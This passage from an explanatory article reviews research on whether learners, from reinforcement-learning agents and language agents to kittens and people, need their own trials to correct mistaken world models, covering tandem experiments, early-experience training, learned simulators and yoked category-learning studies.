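In another version, the passive learner received the active learner's final world model, which then stayed fixed. This had no comparable benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the world model has to be corrected for as long as the policy keeps changing, because a changed policy can expose errors that earlier policies did not. They had not yet tested this by switching off the feedback partway through an active learner's training.

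A small difference between two learners' initial networks may eventually lead to a large difference in performance. Chen and colleagues blended the active learner's initial network with different random numbers, and even a small proportion of these had this effect. They ran this test only once for each blend, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

### Expert data and exploratory data

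Chen and colleagues tested whether the passive learner struggles because the active learner's record contains too much failure. They split the record at 500,000 steps and called the later half expert data, because it mainly contained attempts that earned high rewards. A passive learner given only this half did worse than one given the whole record, and its errors on its own practice runs were much larger.

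Chen and colleagues also trained a learner on a random half of the whole record. It had the same amount of data and generally did better, so the result comes from losing the useful early mistakes rather than from having less data. In the maze, the early half alone eventually worked better than the random half. This exception fits the same explanation, because the active learner had solved the maze early and the later half of its record was mostly repetition.

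But these "experts" were learners later in their training, and their policies were still changing. A fully trained expert would probably vary its actions less. Fujimoto and colleagues had tested that case by giving a learner a million steps from a fully trained hopping robot. The learner overestimated the value of actions the expert hadn't taken, soon began to prefer them, and failed to learn the task.

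To collect more varied data, Chen and colleagues had the active learner train several predictors and rewarded it for going where the predictors disagreed. A separate policy learned the real task from the same data. Passive learners trained on these data generally did better than the active learner, and tandem learners did about as well. The active learner's task policy didn't choose the data either, so it lost most of its usual advantage.

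In hard tasks, such as running on four legs or picking up and placing an object, much of the data from pure exploration was irrelevant, and all the learners did much worse with it than with data from an agent pursuing the task. Rewarding the agent for both exploring and doing the task worked better. The best weight on exploration was 0.5 for the four-legged runner but 0.9 for the maze and the robot arm.

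Hansen and Wang's results for expert data look quite different, which makes them a useful check. They adapted their existing world model to ten new simulated tasks, with 50 recorded attempts per task. They varied who produced the attempts, then measured how well a planner performed with each resulting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
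| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Seeking out the model's likely errors | 0.325 |
| Trained expert | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | 0.362 |
| All of these sources | 0.390 |

Here expert data worked as well as human play and somewhat better than a deliberate search for errors. The model had already learned from varied data, including random and altered actions, so the expert's attempts didn't have to provide all the variety. The planner also tested the model mainly near routes to the goal, as Hansen and Wang point out. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each task had only three test runs.

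The world models trained on expert data and on human play also differed, even though the two kinds of data led to equal task scores. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions in test records and divided the resulting prediction error by the error with the original actions. A model that ignores actions would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was 2.04 after training on expert data and 2.42 after training on human play, so the model trained on human play depended more on the agent's actions.

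### Letting the passive learner test its own model

Chen and colleagues next let the passive learner act for itself occasionally. It added the new data to the active learner's record and continued training as before. In one version, it acted for 2,000 of every 20,000 steps, which generally brought it up to the active learner's level and considerably reduced its prediction errors.

A 1% share was less reliable. In some tasks the learner improved after each new batch, then declined until the next one. It sometimes did worse than with no data of its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that such additions may disrupt the model but be too infrequent to correct it.

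The amount a learner needed varied from task to task, so they also tried using the world model's error as a trigger. Every 5,000 steps, the learner made four practice runs and calculated:

error on its own practice runs ÷ error on the stored record

If this ratio was above 1.35, the learner's model had failed the test, and the learner collected another 2,000 steps. Otherwise it continued with the data it had. For example, an error of 3 on the learner's own runs and 2 on the record gives a ratio of 1.5, which suggests that the learner's policy is taking it somewhere the record covers poorly.

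With this rule, the learner performed about as well as with the fixed 10%, but it added data equal to only 5.67% of the original record on average. The share ranged from zero in two tasks to 20% in a task where an arm had to reach a small target, and was 4.6% in the maze with camera images.

These percentages leave out the practice runs used to calculate the ratio. Over a million steps, the learner makes 200 checks of four runs each. A run in the maze lasts 500 steps, so the checks take at least 400,000 steps, more than eight times as many as the learner added to its data. Less frequent checks would reduce the number of steps, but the figure of about 6% still covers only the trials the learner trained on, not all the trials it had to make.

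Prediction error can also be a misleading trigger. Some outcomes are random, so a model will predict them badly however much data it has. In a game about crossing a busy road, one passive learner had a low prediction error even though it played badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the error stayed low because each collision immediately sent the player back to the familiar starting point, before large errors could build up.

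Chen and colleagues would have preferred a measure that needs no practice runs, and Hansen and Wang's search for errors may offer one. Their world model stores each image as a compressed code. They convert a predicted code into an image and back, then measure how much the code has changed. A large change suggests that the model has predicted something unlike anything it learned to represent. In about 9,000 test sequences, this measure and two similar ones had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of the model's predictions.

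The learner can calculate this measure before it acts. Hansen and Wang had it simulate several courses of action and carry out the one with the highest predicted error. This raised the planner's score from 0.276 to 0.325 without help from an expert. They used the measure to choose where to collect data, and it might also help a learner decide when to collect it.

### When another agent's mistakes are enough

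In the tandem experiments, the passive learner struggled because its data contained its partner's mistakes rather than its own. Other agents' mistakes can still be useful, though. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), a robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the researchers added 8,000 failed attempts with noisy actions to the training data. The success rate of a policy that copied actions fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, because it copied the failures too. A policy that trained inside a world model improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but the contrast makes sense because a failed push still shows accurately how the block moves when pushed.

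Research on robotic grasping provides stronger evidence. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that existing world models predicted failed contacts barely better than a method that assumes nothing will move. The researchers made 62,000 simulated trajectories by shifting, turning or mistiming successful grasps. Training on these improved the models' predictions for real failures as well, even though none of the training examples came from the learner's own policy.

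Xu and colleagues found something similar on a physical robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down. They trained one model only on successes and another on a mixture that included 90 failures from altered demonstrations. Across two tests with a total of 30 failing action sequences, the first model predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure 27 times, and the second 10 times. In their earlier comparison in simulation, a model had even learned more about failing actions from altered demonstrations than from fresh failures of the robot's own policy.

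A learner's own trials help correct its model because they show what follows from the actions its current policy favours. Someone else who knows or guesses those actions can supply the same information, so the learner's own trials have no special power. The altered demonstrations covered many ways of spoiling a grasp, so they were likely to include the mistakes the learner's policy would make. In a tandem experiment, the active learner makes only the mistakes its own policy leads to, so its data may leave out those the passive learner would make.

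A large and varied record can also make up for a learner not running its own trials, especially if the learner stays close to the recorded behavior. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a later version of the Dreamer program on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The program learned without ever acting in the real game. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. A policy that copied human play, built on a large pretrained model, made the pickaxe in 11% of games.

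Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against the errors that passive learners tend to make. They penalised the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it had copied, which limits its chances to exploit false rewards. They also had the policy copy sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks, while training the world model on sequences drawn evenly from the whole record so that the model wouldn't become too optimistic.

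Much of what this world model learned didn't require a record of the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on all the video but only 100 hours of keyboard and mouse actions. On two measures of image quality, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having every action. They trained another version with actions from the game's ordinary landscape but only video from its two other worlds. In those worlds, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement.

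## Language agents trained with and without their own trials

The Minecraft program didn't need its own trials because it had 2,541 hours of varied play to learn from. *Language agents*, which use a language model to take actions such as clicking on web pages or running code, often train on much narrower records of successful work. But they can read error messages and explanations, so researchers can vary both the kind of feedback the agents get and who produced it.

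### Trying what the expert didn't do

Zhang and colleagues, whose flight-booking agent never saw an error message, tested a remedy they call *early experience*. It adds the agent's own trials to an expert's record:

1. At each situation in the record, the agent picks several actions that the expert didn't take.
2. It carries out each action in the environment and records what it observes next.
3. It trains on these outcomes as well as on the expert's actions.

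The agent needs no reward for this. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using the outcomes. In the first, *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict them, using the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is what the agent observed next. This loss rises whenever the agent predicts the wrong outcome, whereas the imitation loss did not depend on what happened after an action. The same network then trains on the expert's actions as usual.

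In the second, *self-reflection*, the agent's language model receives the outcomes of the expert's action and of the alternatives. It explains why the expert's action was better, and the agent learns to produce that explanation and then the expert's action. For example, if the expert clicked on a $15 shirt and the agent tried a $30 one, the explanation might be that the $30 shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget.

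Each trial goes only one step away from the expert's route. In the two-corridor world, the learner would take one step to the right at the entrance and then stop. The wall is halfway along the corridor, so this trial would not reveal the mistake unless the learner could see the wall from where it stopped.

### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The table gives the smallest model's results as success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures how closely its answers match the correct ones.

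| Environment | Task | Imitation only | With outcome prediction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores described in text | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Experiments in a text-based laboratory | 51.6 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips of several days | 19.4 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| SearchQA | Answering questions that need several searches | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
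| BFCLv3 | Using software tools over several turns | 21.3 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service for a shop | 24.3 | 26.1 | 28.7 |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| WebArena | Tasks on realistic websites | 6.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Both methods improved on imitation in every environment and for all three models, with the same number of training steps. The largest gain was on WebShop, from 41.8% to 60.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 4.6 points there from the same method, and no model gained more than 3.3 points on SearchQA. Predicting outcomes helped most on WebShop, where pages respond in regular ways, while explanations helped most with travel plans, which have to satisfy many constraints at once.

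The trials also reduced the number of demonstrations the agent needed. On WebShop, the 8-billion-parameter model did better when trained with early experience on one eighth of the demonstrations than when trained by imitation on all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half of the demonstrations to do better. But to train the ALFWorld agent to predict outcomes, Zhang and colleagues added eight alternatives to each of 21,031 expert steps, which required about 168,000 trials.

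Success rates measure the agent's policy, so they are only indirect evidence that its world model improved. A test on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks gives more direct evidence, because a copied policy is most likely to fail when conditions change. With imitation alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 80.5% on familiar tasks to 63.3% on unfamiliar ones. When the model had also learned to predict outcomes, the rate fell only from 85.9% to 78.1%, so the advantage from this training grew from 5.4 points to 14.8. On unfamiliar tool-using tasks, the same model's advantage was only 0.9 points, so this benefit varied widely too.

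Zhang and colleagues also trained agents further with rewards in three environments. Agents that had started with early experience performed better at the end than those that had started with imitation alone.

### Explanations with and without outcomes

An agent might improve simply because it learns to explain itself or finds out which actions the expert rejected. Zhang and colleagues tested both possibilities with the 8-billion-parameter model.

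| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explanations without alternatives or outcomes | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's action to alternatives, without outcomes | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting outcomes | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explanations based on outcomes | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Training the agent on explanations it wrote without seeing any outcomes made it worse, nearly halving its success on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to false statements in the explanations, which the agent learned to repeat. An agent that uses a mistaken world model to explain the expert's choice can give a plausible reason that the demonstration doesn't contradict.

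The third row suggests that the gain doesn't come only from seeing outcomes. Learning to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives gave about half of the WebShop gain, although the agent never saw what the alternatives led to. However, training with this method collapsed within tens of steps, and the table gives its best result before the collapse.

For outcome prediction on ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues chose the alternative actions at random from those permitted, so another agent could have carried out the same trials. The gain there is evidence that wider coverage helps, but it doesn't show that the trials had to fit the learner's particular doubts. For the explanations, the agent itself proposed up to three alternatives.

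The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the new trials from the effect of practice in predicting. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes a design that could help. It keeps the teacher and the recorded runs fixed, but trains the agent to predict the recorded observations as well as the actions. The agent has no additional trials, so any difference from ordinary imitation must come from learning to predict the observations.

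Later versions of early experience may also reintroduce the shortage of failures. *Counterfactual Distillation*, a 2026 paper on learning from reflection, compares its own method with a reimplementation of the prediction method that uses no expert demonstrations. The agent attempted each task four times, and the researchers took three steps from its highest-scoring attempt. The trials were the agent's own, but this selection favours attempts in which little went wrong.

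Another weakness of self-reflection is that the prompt tells the model to justify the expert's action even when an alternative is just as good. The model then has to argue for a difference that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations worked best with two to four alternatives. They suggest that larger sets sometimes include other actions that lead to success, which blurs the contrast with the expert's action. Outcome prediction doesn't require the expert to be right, and it kept improving as they added alternatives.

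### Mistakes that the experts share

Zhang and colleagues present early experience as a step towards a broader programme. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, because imitation limits them to what people already know and passes on people's mistakes.

Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from human thought and expert answers of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. More examples from the same period would not have exposed the errors, because the experts shared them. To make progress, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that does not test its ideas against reality in this way becomes an "echo chamber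 of existing human knowledge".

Their proposed remedy includes a world model that the agent keeps correcting. For example, a health assistant could predict how recommending a gym will change a user's sleep, then compare the prediction with what happens. To show what experience can add, they cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while interacting with a proof checker.

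In the example of the ancient experts, the learner adopts their mistake, as it would from an expert who wrongly believes there is a wall. Even asking for an explanation wouldn't help.

But the history of physics shows only that somebody had to run the experiments. A student can learn that an old theory is wrong by reading about those experiments. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of its experience. They make a good case against relying only on demonstrations from people who share a mistake, but they don't establish that every learner must run its own trials.

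Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from rewards that the environment supplies, such as exam results or a user's heart rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that many websites offer no such signal. For example, a form may appear to go through without showing whether each entry was right. Early experience doesn't need a reward, but an agent still can't discover a mistake by trying a wrong entry if the page looks the same as it does after a correct one.

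### Turning failed predictions into rules

A language agent can also correct its world model without further training. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, built a system named WorldMind that stores corrections as text. It works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action and writes down what it expects to happen.
2. It acts, and a language model summarises the result.
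3. A language model checks whether the result directly contradicts the prediction.
4. If it does, a language model works out the cause and writes a rule for avoiding the error.

For example, the agent may expect that it can put an object on a table from across the room. When the environment rejects the action, WorldMind stores the rule that the agent must first go to the table. It also stores short accounts of how the agent completed tasks. In later tasks, the agent looks up the two most relevant entries.

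Ren and colleagues tested WorldMind with two older OpenAI models in two household simulators, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and simulator | No stored lessons | Lessons from successes | Rules from errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, EB-ALFRED | 44.4 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, EB-Habitat | 43.6 | 47.2 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
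| GPT-4.1-mini, EB-ALFRED | 41.2 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, EB-Habitat | 41.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Ren and colleagues write that the rules from errors improve task completion more, but in their figures the lessons from successes did better in all four comparisons. In one comparison, the rules alone did worse than using neither. Adding the rules to the lessons from successes raised the completion rate by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. This gain modestly supports the value of failed predictions, and the results for the lessons from successes suggest that agents learn from those too.

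The rules and lessons together did help the agent avoid impossible actions. With GPT-3.5-turbo in EB-Habitat, failures from invalid actions fell from 105 to 67, but failures from running out of time rose from 4 to 30. An agent may learn to avoid invalid actions, such as putting down an object from across the room, and still not know how to finish the task.

On three groups of EB-ALFRED tasks, the memory helped only when the system included the check against reality in step 3. The full system met 58.9% of the required conditions, compared with 45.0% with the memory switched off and 33.9% with the memory on but without the check. A standard agent with a different prompt met 54.7% on the same tasks, so some of the rise from 45.0% to 58.9% only makes up for a weak starting point. In another test, Ren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the stored lessons with false ones. The agent's score on a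 basic group of tasks fell from 63.0% to 46.7%, below the 55.3% that the standard agent reached without any stored lessons.

### A reward that existed only in the simulator

WorldMind's agent has to perform in the household simulators themselves, so their responses can show that its predictions are wrong. But a *learned* simulator is itself a world model and can be wrong about the environment. Developers use learned simulators when real trials are slow or expensive.

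Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, compared training language agents with and without their own trials. Their agents attempted the same task several times and could read the record of their earlier attempts. On 749 programming tasks, an agent with this record solved 76.4%, while an agent without it solved 5.3%. Gou and colleagues wanted the agent to keep this improvement after they removed the record.

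Training the agent to copy the recorded attempts barely raised its success rate, to 8.0%. Whether the record comes from an expert or from the agent itself, copying teaches the agent to repeat actions without using what they led to. In a second method, an agent that could read about all the attempts decided what it would do now at each point in the record. A copy without the record then learned to make the same decisions and solved 51.4% of the tasks. A standard method that learns from rewards reached 17.7% after about 505 attempts per task, over nine times as many as the second method used.

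The second method makes no new trials, because it stops as soon as the agent has chosen an action. Gou and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate what would happen next, and tested this on text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads the results. The simulator was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

In a detective game, the agent was in a closet and typed "dance" to try something silly. The simulator reported that dancing wasn't possible there, but also that the score had gone up by ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next. The real game had given it no such reward.

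Gou and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't estimate how often it happens. In their tests, simulation usually did harm. Across five games, an agent without simulated outcomes kept on average 83.8% of the improvement that came from reading the record. With one simulated outcome between two decisions, it kept 57.3%. In the detective game, the figure fell to 19.2% when the agent simulated up to 100 decisions in a row. The agent did better with simulation in one of the five games.

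The likelihood argument explains why a simulated trial can't expose an error in the simulator. Suppose the learner in the two-corridor world gives odds of 9 to 1 that the right-hand corridor is open, and it imagines walking down it. The real wall doesn't affect what the learner imagines, so the imagined result is equally likely with or without the wall. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds should stay at 9 to 1.

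If the learner mistakes an imagined exit for a real one, it becomes more confident in its error. Suppose it expects to get through an open corridor 99% of the time and a blocked one 1% of the time, perhaps because somebody might have removed the wall. Its odds that the corridor is open then rise 99-fold, to 891 to 1, though it hasn't taken a step. The mistake resembles self-delusion in sequence models, where a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

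A trial inside one's own model therefore doesn't test that model. It can still help a learner work out what the model implies, such as which of several imagined routes is shortest. A simulator that learned from other data may also contain information the agent lacks, but checking the simulator requires comparing it with the environment. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training on imagined next states and using labels from two branches that an agent has actually run.

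### Real trials that never reach the answer

Even real trials may not test anything new if the agent keeps doing what it already prefers. Gou and colleagues built a game in which the agent presses three coloured buttons in a row. Only one of the 18 possible sequences wins, and the agent learns whether it has won only at the end.

Before training, the agent strongly favoured two sequences. When one of them, green-blue-red, was the winning code, the agent won 60% of the time at first and 100% after eight rounds of training. In another run, where the code was red-red-green, the agent made 256 attempts in each round but never found it. The training method compares the rewards of attempts in the same round, so it cannot improve the agent when every attempt in a round fails.

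If the agent picks the right sequence with probability p, the chance of finding it at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 256 attempts, success is almost certain if p = 1/18, but the chance is only about 2.5% if p = 1/10,000. A learner that remembered each failed sequence and never repeated one would need at most 18 attempts in the first case. The second run also allowed more attempts per round, which should have made its code easier to find.

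### Learning from somebody else's corrections

A learner needs feedback from outside its world model, but that feedback can come from another agent's trials. Ren and colleagues showed this by swapping the stored lessons of two models. In EB-Habitat, GPT-4.1-mini completed 50.8% of tasks with its own lessons and 54.2% with those from GPT-3.5-turbo. In EB-ALFRED, GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well with GPT-4.1-mini's lessons (48.8%) as with its own (48.0%). The lessons came from successes as well as errors, so the swap doesn't isolate the value of another agent's mistakes.

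Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, examined mistakes more directly. They trained small sequence models on written records of journeys across a grid of 400 squares, some of which carried a heavy penalty. In one set of records, an expert always took the best route. In the other, a novice headed for the goal, ignoring the penalties. After two consecutive moves on penalty squares, an expert took over and completed the journey.

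The models never moved through the grid during training, so both groups learned passively. Yu and colleagues then tested them on new journeys:

- When the journey required a detour around penalty squares, models trained only on experts generally made the detour. Models trained on novices with corrections found valid routes to the goal but went through the penalty squares.
- When the journey began on a penalty square, models trained only on experts failed to produce valid routes. Models trained on corrections often did so, and sometimes found the best one.

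The learner acquired a good policy from the expert records, but its world model still had a gap for squares that experts never entered. It filled some of this gap from records of corrections, without running any trials of its own.

Training on the corrections also taught the models to imitate the novice, so Yu and colleagues labelled which parts of each record came from a novice and which from an expert. They also reduced the records of experts acting alone to 500, or 0.5% of the total. When asked to continue as an expert, models trained with labels found the best route around the penalty squares about 30% of the time, while models trained without them almost never did.

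However, the models trained with labels came to depend on them and failed entirely when a test did not start with the expert label. Labelling only some of the records made the models more robust. Records of corrections were more useful than records of novices acting alone, but only when expert records made up 5% of the data or less.

### Learning how to test

A learner can also learn to run its own tests by watching an expert. Suppose it watches recordings of an expert entering hundreds of unfamiliar buildings, and in each one the expert explores both corridors before taking the shorter open one. A learner that copies this behaviour will also explore both corridors of a new building. It will then find out whether a wall blocks either one, which it couldn't have learned from the recordings.

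In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a learner only by having it copy records of an expert. Each round had five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causes and effects. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action.

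In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. A learner that had only memorised which variables affect which would therefore fail. Lampinen and colleagues let the learner carry out its own interventions before asking it to maximise E, and it earned close to the highest possible reward.

Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest value of E, could have earned some of this reward. But the learner's choices matched the best action more often than they matched any simple rule Lampinen and colleagues tried. A further experiment showed that the learner had to intervene during the test, not just observe the variables.

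In a second version, only five of ten variables mattered in each round. A signal showed which five, and the expert intervened only on those. The learner chose its interventions correctly for combinations of variables it had never seen together in training, so it had learned to adapt its experiments to the problem rather than just repeat a fixed routine.

This is strong evidence against the view that passive learners can't learn to investigate causes. It doesn't contradict the qualified claim, because the learner discovered the influence of D on E through its own trials. The demonstrations were also unusual because they showed an expert finding things out, whereas the expert in the two-corridor world already knows the way. This expert had no private tip like the one about the boxes and the frog, since it based its final choice on experiments the learner could see.

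Gou and colleagues' programming results also show the difference between learning to test and learning the answer. After their agent trained on lessons from 749 tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose from 5.3% to 51.4%, but on 494 new tasks it rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The agent had learned some skills it could use elsewhere, but most of the improvement was on problems it had already solved.

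### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also tested learners in a world of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the learner earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these properties, without being told which. It could first use a magic wand to change objects and see which choices earned a reward. During training, the environment supplied explanations, for example that shape was the relevant property and that a particular object was the only square. Learners that practised predicting these explanations learned the task more readily than those that didn't.

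In another test, the rewarded object was always unique in all three properties, so the records couldn't show which property mattered, just as the balancing robot's movements couldn't single out one model. When a different object was later unique in each property, learners that had practised predicting explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had practised with explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation can therefore settle a question that the demonstrations leave open, but the learner will follow it whether or not it is true.

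This fits with the harm Zhang and colleagues found. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the explanations came from an environment that had access to the correct answer. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' control wrote its own explanations without seeing any outcomes, so they could contain its existing mistakes.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They showed it four worked examples in which only two of the three properties were ever relevant. It could then choose suitable experiments and use their results when the third property was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Text from the internet contains many accounts of experiments and of people tracking down faults in programs. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a record of an intervention still describes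 an intervention even when the reader did not carry it out.

Lampinen and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from these results. Their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the learners had few possible experiments to choose from. The learners in the simpler world also had an unlimited supply of fresh expert records. The researchers don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect learners that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies in general.

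## Experiments on people and animals that choose or receive observations

Ostrovski and colleagues copied a learning program for their tandem experiments. Psychologists cannot copy a person or a kitten, so they pair an active learner with a yoked one.

### Two kittens with one view

In the experiment that inspired the tandem design, Held and Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and then put them in a lit carousel in pairs. One kitten walked, and its movements were mechanically transferred to a small carriage carrying the other, so both saw much the same scene. Held and Hein then tested each kitten on a *visual cliff*, a glass surface with a floor just below one side and an apparent drop below the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

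The study was small, with ten pairs of kittens. A kitten has to learn how its view changes when it moves. Both kittens in a pair had the same view, so both saw the floor come closer each time the walking kitten stepped forward. The riding kitten's own steps didn't cause this change, so its data included the situations but not the actions. It wasn't watching an expert either, since both kittens were new to seeing.

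Hein and colleagues (1970) tested whether riding made kittens unresponsive in general by letting them see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they rode. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed it with the eye it had used while riding.

Attention is harder to rule out. Walk and colleagues (1988) let some carried kittens watch toy cars race round a track. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to recognise the drop without walking, while kittens that had similar light but less to hold their attention did not.

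Prism experiments are closer to the correction of a mistaken world model, because a prism that shifts the view sideways makes an adult's existing expectations wrong. Held and Hein (1958) asked people to mark where they saw the corners of a square, and let them practise by looking at their own hand through such a prism. People learned to compensate if they moved the hand themselves, but not if they kept it still or an experimenter moved it.

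Other laboratories had trouble repeating such results, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. Critics pointed out that a hand seen through a prism appears to be somewhere other than where it feels, whether the person moves it or someone else does. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that active movement helps people adapt but isn't necessary. This counts against the strong claim, because people can discover the shift without acting for themselves.

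### Designing antennas

Later experiments asked people to discover a rule, which lets researchers work out what each person believes while learning. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) showed 180 students pictures of television antennas, each of which received one of two channels. Each antenna was a circle with a line through its centre, and the circle's size and the line's angle varied. The channel depended on one of these features for half the students and on a combination of both for the other half.

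The students learned in one of three ways:

- Active learners designed each antenna themselves and then saw its channel.
- Another group saw antennas that a computer had drawn at random from the two categories.
- Yoked learners each saw the antennas that one active learner had designed.

Everyone went through eight rounds of 16 examples, with a test on 32 new antennas after each round. The active learners were the most accurate. The table gives their average lead in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

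| Rule | Lead over learners with random examples | Lead over yoked learners |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Both features | 0.67 | 1.10 |

A lead of 0.69 means that the average active learner did better than about three quarters of the people who received random examples.

The yoked learners did no better than those given random examples, which is surprising because the yoked examples should have been more informative. As the active learners gained experience, they designed antennas closer to the true boundary between the channels, where the channel is hardest to guess and learners gain the most information from the answer.

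MacDonald and Frank, in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated Markant and Gureckis's 2014 experiment with people recruited online. For one-feature rules, active learners outperformed learners given random examples by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. A second experiment, with about 200 participants, confirmed that yoked learners did worse than active learners who had seen the same examples.

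### Two learners with different boundaries

In 2014, Markant and Gureckis proposed that people choose observations to test their current hypothesis, so the results address their own doubts better than other people's. They called this a *hypothesis-dependent sampling bias*.

For example, suppose antenna sizes run from 0 to 100, and antennas above 60 receive channel 2. Ann believes the boundary is at 40, and Ben believes it is at 80. They would expect different results from the same two tests:

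| Size tested | Ann expects | Ben expects | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 | Channel 1 |
| 70 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |

Ann is unsure about sizes near 40, so she might well test 50 and immediately find out that she is wrong. Ben, watching the same test, would see what he expected. A test at 70 would expose his mistake, but Ann has less reason to try it because it is far from her boundary.

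A perfect reasoner who kept track of every possible boundary wouldn't have this problem. They would conclude from the test at 50 that the boundary is higher, whoever chose the test. Fit matters to a learner who holds one guess at a time and changes it only when something contradicts it. Markant and Gureckis based their argument on models in which people test hypotheses this way.

In the 2010 experiment, Markant and Gureckis used each student's test answers to estimate where that student thought the boundary was, then measured how far the next round's examples were from it. The examples were closer to the student's own boundary in the active group than in the yoked group. In every active and yoked group, students whose examples were closer to their own boundary were also more accurate, with correlations between distance and accuracy from −0.41 to −0.79.

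The examples' distance from the *true* boundary predicted accuracy only for the active learners. Among yoked learners with a one-feature rule, those who received the best examples by this measure tended to do slightly worse, though that could be chance.

These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it, because accuracy could explain the fit rather than result from it. A yoked student who has already found the right boundary will have a guess close to the antennas that a good partner designs.

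### When the rule depends on both features

People who choose their own tests can also fail to discover a mistake. In the 2014 experiment, many active learners assumed that a single feature determined the channel when the rule combined two features. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) write in *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* that these learners varied only that feature. They gathered less useful information and did worse on the test than people who received random examples.

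For example, suppose size and angle both run from 0 to 100, and an antenna receives channel 2 if the two add up to more than 100. A learner who thinks only size matters leaves the angle at 50 and varies the size. Every antenna above size 50 then receives channel 2, and the rest receive channel 1. The learner concludes that the boundary is at size 50, and further tests at that angle will always fit this conclusion. But an antenna of size 30 with an angle of 80 also receives channel 2.

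The learner is in the same position as someone watching the balancing robot, where the expert's fixed gain kept the data on a single line. Random examples would soon reveal the mistake. If they were spread evenly over all sizes and angles, a quarter would contradict the learner's rule, so the chance of seeing at least one contradiction in ten examples would be 94%.

However, the reversal doesn't appear in every experiment. In the 2010 experiment and in MacDonald and Frank's own, active learners did better on both kinds of rule. MacDonald and Frank also describe the 2014 result for two-feature rules as the lack of an advantage for active learners, which is a weaker claim than a disadvantage. Both descriptions could be right if the people who varied one feature did badly and others in the group did well.

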